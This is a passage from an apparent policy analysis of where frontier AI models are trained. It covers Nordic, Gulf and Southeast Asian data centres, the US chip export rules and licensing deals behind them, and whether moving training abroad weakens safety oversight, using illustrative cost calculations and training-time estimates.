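Nscale is building a data centre in Glomfjord, Norway, for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to EconoTimes. ByteDance is barred from buying the best Nvidia chips but chose a country with relatively strict rules, which complicates the idea that restrictions push Chinese developers towards lenient countries. The site is six months late. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026) lists a transformer fire, leaks in the cooling system and limits set by local authorities among the causes.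 Since November, the suppliers may need a US licence, depending on how many chips ByteDance rents and what it uses them for.

Norway lacks the grid capacity for a very large data centre. Nscale's proposed gigawatt site at Hemnes can go ahead only if other companies leave a grid queue that is already full (Valle, 2026, *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*). Small projects may still get the fast Nordic grid connections that the investment firm EQT praises on its page *AI has an energy problem. The Nordics offer a solution*. Nscale is meanwhile building a giant campus in West Virginia with its own gas power plant. The campus should start up at the end of 2027 and could become the largest AI data centre in the United States (Sævold, 2026, *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd*). Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $44.6 billion for capacity there.

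The French AI developer Mistral invested in data centres in Sweden and France in early 2026, which makes Sweden one of the likelier places in the region for training. Microsoft has promised $3.2 billion for cloud and AI facilities in Sweden, and the developer EcoDataCenter is building on a former paper mill site in Borlänge. In Finland, Google is expanding its campus, and the American company Groq has opened a site for its own chips, which run finished models. Finnish authorities handle permits in parallel, which helps explain the country's high ranking in the cost model, but Datacenter Forum reports that they also ordered Google to halt work on data centres.

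Denmark's known AI leases are small. Iceland has similar advantages but produces only about 20 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of roughly 2.3 GW, and aluminium smelters use most of it. A single gigawatt campus would need more than two-fifths of the total.

Nobody appears to have identified a frontier model trained in any of these countries. The small size of their AI sites is a simpler explanation than strict law, though law may also be a reason. The largest known site running there has about 3% of Colossus 2's power. OpenAI blamed energy costs and "regulatory uncertainty" for pausing a similar project in Britain, but it is unclear whether the company meant safety rules. In Norway, its reported reason was money. The Nordic case is therefore only weak evidence about whether safety law deters frontier training.

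### What uncertain rules do to investment

A company choosing between countries has to guess whether today's export rules will last. Economists analyse decisions like this with real-options theory, which treats the ability to postpone an investment as something like a financial option. The firm can wait for more information before deciding, but it loses that option once it builds. It therefore gains more by waiting or choosing a less risky project when the future is more uncertain and the money is harder to recover. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is the standard account.

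Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A company can build a site abroad that earns 12 if it gets a chip licence and loses 30 if it does not, because it is left with an empty building. At home it can earn a certain 8. If the chance of a licence is p, the foreign site is better when

12p − 30(1 − p) > 8,

which means p has to be above about 90%. Now take a company that rents its chips and has no suitable site at home. It earns 12 with a licence but loses only 5 without one, since it owns no building. It goes ahead when

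12p − 5(1 − p) > 0,

or when p is above 29%.

These two companies differ in two ways, so it helps to change one thing at a time.

| Company | Loss without a licence | Value of home option | Goes abroad if the chance of a licence is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builder with a home site | 30 | 8 | 90% |
| Renter with a home site | 5 | 8 | 76% |
| Builder without a home site | 30 | 0 | 71% |
| Renter without a home site | 5 | 0 | 29% |

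With either difference alone, the company still needs a chance of more than 70%. Only a firm that rents and has no alternative will accept poor odds. Unpredictable rules therefore discourage firms that can build at home much more than firms that cannot.

The option to wait makes the builder more cautious about building abroad straight away. Suppose it can wait for the licence decision and then pick the better site, but the delay reduces its payoff by 2. Waiting is then worth 12p + 8(1 − p) − 2, or 6 + 4p. That beats building at home if p is above 50%, and building abroad straight away is best only if p is above about 95%. If the delay reduces the payoff by more than 4, waiting is never the best choice. The cost model suggests that delay is expensive in this industry, so American companies facing an uncertain foreign licence would more often build at home than wait.

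The American companies on the UAE exemption list are no longer in that position. They are likely to keep access to chips there and have alternatives at home, so their choice of location should depend on the usual comparison of speed, cost and war risk. A Chinese developer's position is closer to the renter's, though it has some options at home, such as Huawei's chips or a licence for Nvidia's H200. Its threshold is probably between 29% and 76%.

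When a developer rents a data centre, the owner suffers a large loss if the rules change and the tenant leaves, as a Norwegian or Malaysian operator might after the November rule. An owner that expects this will ask for a long contract or advance payment, which increases the renter's possible loss and makes it more cautious too. Even without a ban, frequent rule changes could reduce Chinese developers' training abroad by making it hard to find anyone willing to build for them.

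### What research on pollution havens found

Economists have studied a similar worry for decades, that strict environmental rules drive factories to countries with lax ones. In *Trade, Growth, and the Environment* (2004), Brian Copeland and Scott Taylor distinguished two versions of it. The pollution-haven effect is that stricter rules push some activity abroad. The stronger pollution-haven hypothesis is that when trade barriers fall, polluting industry moves to the countries with the weakest rules. Copeland and Taylor found good evidence for the effect but little for the hypothesis, because other costs usually outweigh the cost of regulation.

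The claim about AI training resembles the pollution haven hypothesis more than the pollution haven effect, because critics fear that when an access deal lowers a trade barrier, training will move to wherever oversight is weakest.

Environmental regulation has had real but modest measured effects on trade and foreign investment. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor's *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. Industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports, but for the average industry regulation accounted for about 10% of the growth in trade. In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), Rema Hanna found that American multinationals regulated under the Clean Air Act increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The heavily regulated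 ones did not favour developing countries, where environmental rules tend to be weaker. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato's review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), concluded that such effects are small compared with those of transport costs, access to skilled workers and closeness to customers.

A first guess for AI is therefore that weak safety law moves a little training, and much less than the supply of power does. The comparison is imperfect, partly because a factory that moves abroad escapes its old country's emission limits, whereas many AI laws apply to the developer or to the market where it sells its model. Moving the data centre may not free the developer from those laws, which makes countries with weak safety law less attractive than the pollution studies would suggest.

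Chip controls can also stop a company from obtaining essential equipment at home at any price, which pollution rules rarely did. Estimates of how factories respond to slightly higher costs are little help in predicting how ByteDance responds to a ban. The pollution studies also averaged over thousands of plants, where a shift of 5% means a small change in emissions. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an effect too small to show up in such averages could still determine where one of the world's most capable models is trained.

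## The Gulf: what access deals have moved

The Gulf deals have so far produced two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi, an undisclosed number of chips in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and no publicly known frontier model. This is little compared with the announced plans, which would have made the Gulf a rival to the United States in AI computing. But the largest of those plans was announced only nineteen months ago, and the region has been at war, or close to it, for about ten of those months.

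### The announcements of 2025

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a plan for a 5 GW AI campus. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 leads the project and is building the first phase, Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate.

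The chip numbers come from press reports, because neither government has published the agreement. Up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year would go to the UAE, a fifth of them to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres there. A gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026). At the reported rate, filling the campus would take about five years.

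Saudi Arabia is pursuing its plans through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. In May 2025 Humain announced a 500 MW cluster, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, the most advanced chips in its Blackwell generation. By the Middle East Institute's ratio of power to chips, that first order would have needed about 36 MW and used about 7% of the cluster's capacity.

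Humain made larger promises in November. Fortune (2025) reported a deal with Nvidia and Amazon to put 150,000 chips in a new "AI Zone" in Riyadh. *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports that Elon Musk announced a joint project with Humain that would also use Nvidia chips. Humain's long-term target seems to have slipped. In October Chavez put it at 7% of the world's AI workloads by 2030, and a month later Fortune put it at 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034.

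### What has arrived

The first large approval for Gulf-owned companies came on 19 November 2025. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the US Department of Commerce announced approval for G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, confirmed that this limit applied to each company, for a total of up to 70,000 across the two countries.

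| Promise | Known progress by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi | Two buildings finished, for 200 MW, but not yet in service |
| 100,000 chips a year for G42 | Up to 35,000 approved in November 2025; a first batch of unknown size in May 2026; no licence needed since July |
| 400,000 chips a year for US companies in the UAE | Some approved for Microsoft, Oracle and others; total unclear |
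| Humain's 500 MW cluster with Nvidia | Up to 35,000 chips approved for Humain; some arrived in December 2025 |
| 150,000 chips in Riyadh's AI Zone | Unclear |
| 500 MW Saudi site for xAI | Unclear |

The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the first chips under the agreement reached the country in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. That was a year after the deal and six months after the approval. Just Security found that this "first batch", of undisclosed size, was all that had reached G42 before BIS lifted the licence requirement in July.

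In early December 2026, Khazna, G42's data centre subsidiary, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the site was entering commissioning, the testing before normal service. Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

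Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still put the site's working capacity at zero. Epoch expects the first 200 MW to provide as much computing capacity as 253,000 H100s, which would take about 100,000 GB300s. G42's November approval covered only about a third of that many GB300s. The rest would have to come from Oracle's allotment or from purchases since July.

Epoch's median estimate is that the full gigawatt will be running in January 2028, which now looks early. The estimate assumed that work on eight more buildings would start soon after Epoch's latest satellite image, from November 2025, but Khazna was only mobilising for the next phase in December 2026. The first two buildings took eighteen months from land clearing to completion, so at that pace the next ones would be ready in mid-2028.

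Less is known about Humain. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) reported that its first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, would open in the second quarter of 2026 if the US government approved the chips. Humain received some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and Just Security reports that some Saudi government services were using the new hardware. Humain's executives offered few specifics about the rest on a Saudi podcast in May 2026. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that in September the company was trying to raise $2.5 billion and maintained that its plan for more than 6 GW was on schedule.

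### Licences and disputes in Washington

Licensing caused the first delay, because Gulf buyers still needed approval under the 2023 rules. Officials also disagreed about the deals. According to a 2025 Just Security article, China hawks distrusted their scale and speed, while officials closer to the technology industry thought China was ready to supply the Gulf if the United States did not.

The Commerce Department reportedly held back approvals until the UAE fulfilled its investment pledges, while State Department officials hinted that they were still worried about sensitive technology. Mackenzie Hawkins of Bloomberg reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* that BIS cleared two American companies, Microsoft and Oracle, to use advanced chips in the UAE before it approved anything for G42, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had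 to meet "very strict conditions".

The deals also became a political liability. Just Security notes that the November 2025 approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42, paid half a billion dollars for a stake in a cryptocurrency firm started by the families of Trump and his envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing does not show that the payment led to the approvals, but it gives a future Congress a reason to look into them.

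It is harder to explain why G42 waited six months for its first chips when Humain, approved the same day, had some within weeks. The US government may have taken longer to settle terms with G42, or G42 may have had nowhere to put the chips. G42's first batch arrived about seven months before the Stargate UAE buildings were finished. Slow licensing may therefore have delayed that site very little, unless uncertainty about the chips made G42 build more slowly.

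### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in the summer, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

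Stargate UAE is more exposed to attack than its owners had disclosed. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Reuters' sources confirmed the location, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

Four sources told Reuters that the UAE now expects to build a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 5 GW campus. Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with extra protection. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to final. G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned, but that the details were under continuous review.

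Dispersing the chips would matter more for training than for inference, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data. A developer could still spread a run over several Emirati sites if the links between them were good enough, but it would lose some of the advantage of having 5 GW in one place. The change therefore makes the later phases somewhat less suited to frontier training. It does not affect the first gigawatt, which would be large enough for a frontier run on its own.

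The war has also disrupted ports and supply chains, and may make skilled workers harder to attract. Just Security cites an estimate that about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with more than 90% in Israel. People who moved to Abu Dhabi for work can leave more easily than those who grew up there.

Electricity could limit the campus even in peacetime. Once finished, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The UAE can connect the first few hundred megawatts quickly, but 5 GW would require a large expansion of the national power system.

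### What 35,000 chips could train

An allotment of 35,000 GB300s sounds small next to the plans, but it is enough to train a large model. Each chip can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training software reaches 40% of that speed, the whole allotment performs

35,000 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.4 = 3.15 × 10^19 operations a second.

To reach 10^26 operations, it would need

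10^26 ÷ (3.15 × 10^19) ≈ 3.2 million seconds, or about 37 days.

Either G42 or Humain could do this with its own allotment if it had received all 35,000 chips, put them at one site and used them for nothing else. The two companies could not easily combine their chips for an 18-day run, because the clusters would be in different countries.

A training run of 10^26 operations is no longer at the frontier. Epoch AI dates the first model above that level to February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, and expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's. Developers no longer publish the figures needed to tell how far the frontier has moved since. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the largest models of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10^27 operations and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the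 most likely example. Nesov is an outsider who inferred this figure from hardware and prices. It may be too low, because the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measures would suggest a higher one.

| Size of run (operations) | 35,000 GB300s | First 200 MW of Stargate UAE, fully equipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25, the EU's threshold | 4 days | 1 day |
| 10^26 | 37 days | 12 days |
| 5 × 10^26, Grok 4 | 6 months | 2 months |
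| 1.3 × 10^27, Nesov's estimate for 2026 | 16 months | 5 months |

The second column uses Epoch AI's figure of 253,000 H100-equivalents and the same 40% utilisation. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve all these times.

With its November allotment alone, G42 could have trained a model of Grok 4's size, but it could not have matched the largest models of 2026 within the nine-month limit for an economical run. The first phase of Stargate UAE could match them, so a lack of hardware will soon no longer explain why nobody trains frontier models in Abu Dhabi.

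### What the companies want the chips for

No leading developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model at a Gulf site. Companies do not always disclose where they train, so a training run there could have gone unnoticed, but until now the region has had few sites that could have hosted one.

OpenAI's stated plans for Abu Dhabi mostly concern inference. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the company wrote that the site could provide computing capacity within a 2,000-mile radius, reaching up to half the world's population, and that the UAE would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. The emphasis on radius suggests inference, since distance to users doesn't affect training. OpenAI also described the wider Stargate programme as "frontier-scale compute capacity", which could include training, but the announcement contains no plan to train a model in the UAE.

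Its partners have described the site in the same way. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the first gigawatt would be enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. In EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export. Microsoft runs its Azure cloud inside G42's data centres, and G42 uses it to host applications and services.

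Humain's plans are more mixed. Saudi officials described the Nvidia cluster as a national asset for training models for government, industry and universities, and Amazon's AI Zone is meant for both training and inference. But the 200 MW of Qualcomm systems that Humain wants to install from 2026 are for inference, according to Covington (2025), the law firm that advised Qualcomm. A Saudi national model also need not be a frontier model, since a good Arabic model for ministries and oil companies could take a small fraction of the computation used to train Grok 4.

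The clearest suggestion of frontier training concerns xAI. MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Receives Latest NVIDIA AI Chips to Power National AI Ambitions* reports that xAI's Saudi site will support future training of the Grok models. This is a minor outlet, and Musk's own words were vaguer. In a statement reproduced by SceneNow, he said that Humain's capabilities would help to build the future of intelligence "faster in Saudi Arabia" and that the partnership would deploy Grok across an entire country. Deploying Grok involves inference, not training. xAI still merits attention because it trains its own frontier models and would be the main user of a 500 MW site, which would be large enough for frontier training.

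The Gulf's best-known models are not evidence of frontier training there. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023 after training it on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s in Amazon's cloud, and those chips may have been outside the UAE. The training run took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 1% of the number used to train Grok 4. G42 and its partners trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, on a supercomputer in California.

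In 2025, Gulf officials hoped that top-end chips would let G42 and Humain train their own frontier models, according to Just Security. By 2026 most new deals were about applying existing technology, such as the banking tools G42 is developing with the Spanish bank Santander. The UAE's AI minister described the build-out as a measured expansion that would not run "blindly" ahead of demand. The change may reflect limits on the chips the two countries could get as much as a change in their goals. Now that G42 can import chips without a licence, its ambitions could grow again.

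### What G42 promised, and what anyone can check

G42 made its most detailed commitments when Microsoft invested in it in 2024. It agreed to check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese entities, in addition to the promises on export law and diversion in its contract with Microsoft. According to Chavez, G42 also screened business partners against the US government's list of restricted parties and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, which went beyond what the contract required. Microsoft also considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design, which would isolate the chips and model weights from the rest of a G42 data centre, both physically and in software.

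These promises do not obviously extend to Stargate UAE. Chavez found in October 2025 that the project had no equivalent contract, and that the two governments were still negotiating detailed security conditions. The approvals a month later depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Commerce Department said BIS would monitor compliance continuously, but it did not publish the requirements. People familiar with the deals told Mackenzie Hawkins that the wider agreements included terms against diversion to foreign adversaries, but would not describe the conditions on the chips. The Middle East Institute, which supports the deals, asked the department to publish the requirements so that companies could build to meet them.

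Humain's public commitments are even more limited. It has pledged not to buy Huawei equipment, but when Chavez compared the Gulf projects, Humain had no published security agreement with Amazon, Nvidia or the US government.

Neither BIS nor the companies appear to have published any audit, inspection result or compliance report. The best indirect evidence that G42 kept its word is that the US government kept approving chips for it and then exempted it from licensing. This evidence is weak because officials had other reasons to reward the UAE, including its support in the war and its investments in the United States. In 2026, Just Security still cited G42's reported ties to Huawei as a likely source of American concern. It also found no sign that the UAE had made new security commitments in return for the exemption, although Emirati officials had reportedly promised that American investors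 would come to own most of G42.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether G42 met the conditions on its first chips, and those conditions have not applied to new chips since July. None of the known conditions concerned model safety.

### How much the deals caused

Since late 2023, shipping advanced chips lawfully to the UAE or Saudi Arabia has required US permission, so every large site there has depended on US policy. But some projects were underway before the agreements of May 2025 and would probably have continued without them under individual licences. The Biden administration approved chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE in September 2024, and Amazon was already planning a $5.3 billion cloud region in Saudi Arabia, separate from its AI Zone with Humain.

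Stargate UAE is more plausibly a product of the deals. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to 9 June 2025, less than four weeks after the two presidents unveiled the campus. G42 evidently had land and money ready and needed a reason to expect chips. OpenAI wrote that it had developed the agreement in close coordination with the US government, and it probably would not have committed to a gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi against the government's wishes.

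Gulf capital and energy were as necessary as US approval of chip exports. Norway has had easy access to the same chips throughout but lacks the grid capacity for a very large site. The Gulf had the money and electricity but got little computing capacity until the US government allowed the chips.

The deals' effect also depends on the comparison. If BIS had never extended its licence requirement to the Gulf, Emirati and Saudi companies would probably have bought more chips, and sooner. Compared with that scenario, US export policy since 2023 has kept computing out of the Gulf, and the access deals have partly undone that. Compared with a continued refusal of large licences, the deals have moved perhaps 200 MW to Abu Dhabi so far, plus whatever Humain has installed. Some of the money would otherwise have gone into data centres in richer countries. The Emirati fund MGX is backing a large site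 near Paris with Mistral, and Humain is working on American data centres with a US partner.

The first phase in Abu Dhabi is small compared with OpenAI's total computing capacity. Epoch AI reports that the company had about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, nearly ten times the size of that phase. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, already has four times the computing capacity that Epoch expects from the Abu Dhabi phase. OpenAI therefore has little reason to train a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, which is within range of Iranian missiles, unless Abilene is full.

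That could change when the full gigawatt is running, but other sites will have grown by then too. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach about 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana should have 3.7 million. In 2025, an American official thought the UAE could have the world's most powerful training site in 2029. To do that, the UAE would have to build several more gigawatts in about a year, and Reuters' sources say it now plans to spread them across the country.

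## Southeast Asia: Chinese developers training on rented chips

Chinese developers' use of data centres in Singapore and Malaysia is the best evidence that US restrictions can move AI training to another country. Nobody has publicly identified a frontier model trained in the Gulf, but people with direct knowledge have told reporters that specific Chinese companies train models in Southeast Asia. The move probably changed safety oversight very little, because these companies still answer to the Chinese government. The move also put their training on hardware that the US government has some power over.

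### What the Financial Times reported

The main source is a 2025 Financial Times investigation that relied on unnamed people with direct knowledge of the arrangements. According to TechSpot's summary, they described a steady shift to data centres abroad from April 2025, when the US government restricted Nvidia's weaker H20 chip. A data-centre executive in Singapore called renting there "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware without breaking US rules.

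The models were Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. The sources said that the companies did parts of their large training runs on clusters abroad, typically with chips from Nvidia's H100 and A100 families. TechSpot does not report which versions of the models were involved, how many chips the companies used or how much of each run was abroad. Its account therefore supports the claim that Chinese developers did serious training in Southeast Asia, but not that they trained any particular model mostly there.

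Whether this was frontier training depends on how one defines "frontier". TechSpot puts both model families in the top tier of international benchmarks, but *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, by the economist Garcia Herrero (2026), describes Chinese models as still catching up.

Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could have reached 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the rented share comes from Southeast Asia, so the region supplies roughly 15% of all the computing power Chinese companies use. The 15% includes every kind of AI work, not only training.

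The New York Times reported that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip diversion, bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips over several years and that Alibaba was its main customer (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*). At $30,000 to $40,000 each, a typical range for an H100, $4 billion would buy 100,000 to 133,000 chips. That many chips at one site could repeat Grok 4's training run in four to five months, but Megaspeed's were probably not all at one site, and American officials suspect that some went to China.

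### Why renting was lawful

US export law traditionally controlled the movement of hardware, software and technical information. A company in Hangzhou that rents a cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, receives none of these. It sends its data and training code over a network to chips that stay in Malaysia, and gets back the weights of its own model.

BIS accepted this reasoning in its opinions of 2009 and 2014, long before anyone rented chips to train large language models. Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS treated hosted software similarly. A foreigner's use of a program on an American server was not an export if the foreigner could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

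The Chinese companies complied with the rules by signing long leases with non-Chinese operators, which kept legal control of the hardware. The leases still defeated much of the rules' purpose, since BIS had restricted the chips largely because of what Chinese companies could train on them.

### Johor, Singapore and their neighbours

Data centres in the region serve many customers, and part of the boom is unrelated to export controls. Singapore, the region's traditional hub, is short of land and power. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has allowed only limited additions since 2022. Much of the demand it could not meet moved to Johor, across a narrow strait.

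Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved data centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion, or about US$30 billion. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia's 117 data centres could together draw up to 23,500 MW. That would exceed the 15,700 MW of computing hardware at all 99 sites on Epoch AI's worldwide list, but most of Malaysia's capacity is still only planned. Only 55 of the 117 data centres were operating in November, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

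Some of the sites are large enough for frontier training. Running 100,000 H100s takes roughly 140 MW, less than a third of the power at DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor. CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, describes DayOne as ByteDance's largest data centre supplier.

Thailand's government approved an 842 billion baht (US$24.8 billion) ByteDance project in 2026 to add servers for TikTok. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also run AI cloud services there, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Less is known about Indonesia. Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese companies own or use more than 45% of capacity in both Malaysia and Thailand, but only 32% across those two countries, Singapore and Indonesia combined. The share in Singapore and Indonesia must therefore be much lower.

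American companies are also large customers. Google has a US$15 billion project in Malaysia. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, ahead of China and Singapore with about RM38 billion each, though these figures appear to cover all industries. Some of the Singaporean investment may also serve Chinese demand, since several operators with Chinese customers are headquartered in Singapore.

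Estimates of the Chinese share differ in what they count:

| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Garcia Herrero, main estimate | 32% of operating capacity in four countries | Known Chinese owners and tenants |
| Garcia Herrero, upper limit | 63% | The same, plus every unidentified tenant |
| New York Times, via Faisal | 29 of 85 large data centres (34%) | Builders with part-Chinese ownership or Chinese customers |

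About a third of the region's data centres have a Chinese connection, according to both the main estimate and the newspaper's count. The gap between 32% and 63% is wide because little is publicly known about tenants. Operators in the region mostly rent out space in their buildings, whereas big American cloud companies often build for themselves.

A Chinese connection also doesn't mean that anyone trains models at the site. Chen Jingwei, a data centre specialist quoted by Yicai Global, attributes the Chinese build-out to local demand from online shopping and to the US ban on advanced chips. Servers that run TikTok for Thai users would be in the region under any export policy.

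### Did the controls cause the move?

The timing is consistent with the controls having caused the move, but does not prove it. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) reports that loans to data centre companies in Asia-Pacific grew from almost nothing to more than $49 billion after 2023. This growth followed the first US chip controls, but it also coincided with a worldwide rush to build AI data centres. Some Chinese demand is older than the controls. Bridge Data Centres opened a Malaysian site for ByteDance in 2022, and the first controls came that October, so the companies had almost certainly planned the site without them in mind.

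April 2025 is also a less clear turning point than it looks, because the Financial Times was still describing a shift abroad later that year, after the US government had agreed in July to license the H20 again. This is possibly because the H20 had only been a substitute for better chips. Chinese developers already had reason to rent those abroad, and they learned from the April restriction that the US could cut off the weaker chips too.

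DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of large language models, provides stronger evidence. People familiar with its operations told the Financial Times that it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the latest bans, and it kept its full-scale training in China while companies that needed more chips went abroad. This is only one comparison, and ByteDance has other reasons to use data centres overseas because, unlike DeepSeek, it has a large foreign business.

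The other companies also seem to have trained abroad mainly to use Nvidia's chips. They still preferred those chips for training, but increasingly ran their finished models in China on Chinese chips. Cheap Malaysian land or electricity would not easily explain why they wanted Nvidia's chips for training in particular, and China has plenty of electricity of its own.

Chinese chips were a poor substitute for Nvidia's in training. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform about 55% to 75% below an H100. On those figures, a developer would need roughly 220,000 to 400,000 of them to match 100,000 H100s, and connecting so many chips would add further difficulty.

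In January 2026 the US government made it somewhat easier for Chinese developers to train in China when it began considering export licences for the H200. The rule in the Federal Register required exporters to certify that American buyers had enough supply and that making chips for China would not use up factory capacity needed for American orders. If export controls were the reason Chinese developers trained abroad, large H200 sales should have brought some training back to China. The Institute for Progress nevertheless expected the share of computing rented abroad to rise in 2027. Without figures on how many H200s arrived, that forecast is weak evidence either way.

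Garcia Herrero describes a trade-off for the Chinese government between relying less on American chips and having enough good chips to compete. If the government discourages purchases of the H200, Chinese developers may keep renting chips abroad even when the US would allow them to buy.

US controls probably moved a substantial amount of Chinese training to Southeast Asia. Without any controls, most of that training would probably have happened in China on imported Nvidia chips. If the US had also banned rentals from the start, some runs would have been smaller or slower instead of moving.

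### Whether oversight became weaker

Alibaba and ByteDance would otherwise have trained in China, where they keep their headquarters and much of their staff. China's rules on AI services apply to a chatbot offered to the Chinese public wherever its developer trained it. Training in Johor therefore removes few of the developer's legal duties.

A Chinese official who wanted to inspect the machines would need Malaysia's cooperation, but could still demand documents from the developer in Hangzhou or Beijing. China therefore loses some oversight, but probably not much. How much oversight a host country adds depends on its AI law and on whether it knows who is using the chips. Malaysia's measures in November covered access to chips, not the behaviour of models.

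Renting chips can also make it harder to find out who is responsible for a training run. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. A Malaysian official who visited the building could learn who rented the space without learning who was training a model there or what the model could do.

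The US government, by contrast, gained some power over Chinese developers from the move. It has almost none over a developer that trains on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, but if the same developer uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the government can require a licence from the operator, as it did in November 2026. Such a licence could in principle require safety tests or reports about large training runs, though BIS has not set such terms.

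This case supports only part of the argument that export policy sends training to places with weak oversight. Export restrictions did move training to Southeast Asia, but most of the legal obligations the developers had in China still applied.

### Responses to the November rule

Operators that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, so nobody can yet tell how much training will stop. The clearest early effects have been on funding for new sites.

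Lenders began to hold back before BIS published anything. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites bankers who said on 13 November that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stopped. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 25 November Bloomberg had identified four loans worth $7.8 billion that faced delays, extra checks or missing lenders.

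| Borrower | Loan | Known Chinese customer | Reported problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders held off for further checks |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Five lenders discussed pulling out |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined to take part |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | Not reported | A private credit fund withdrew |

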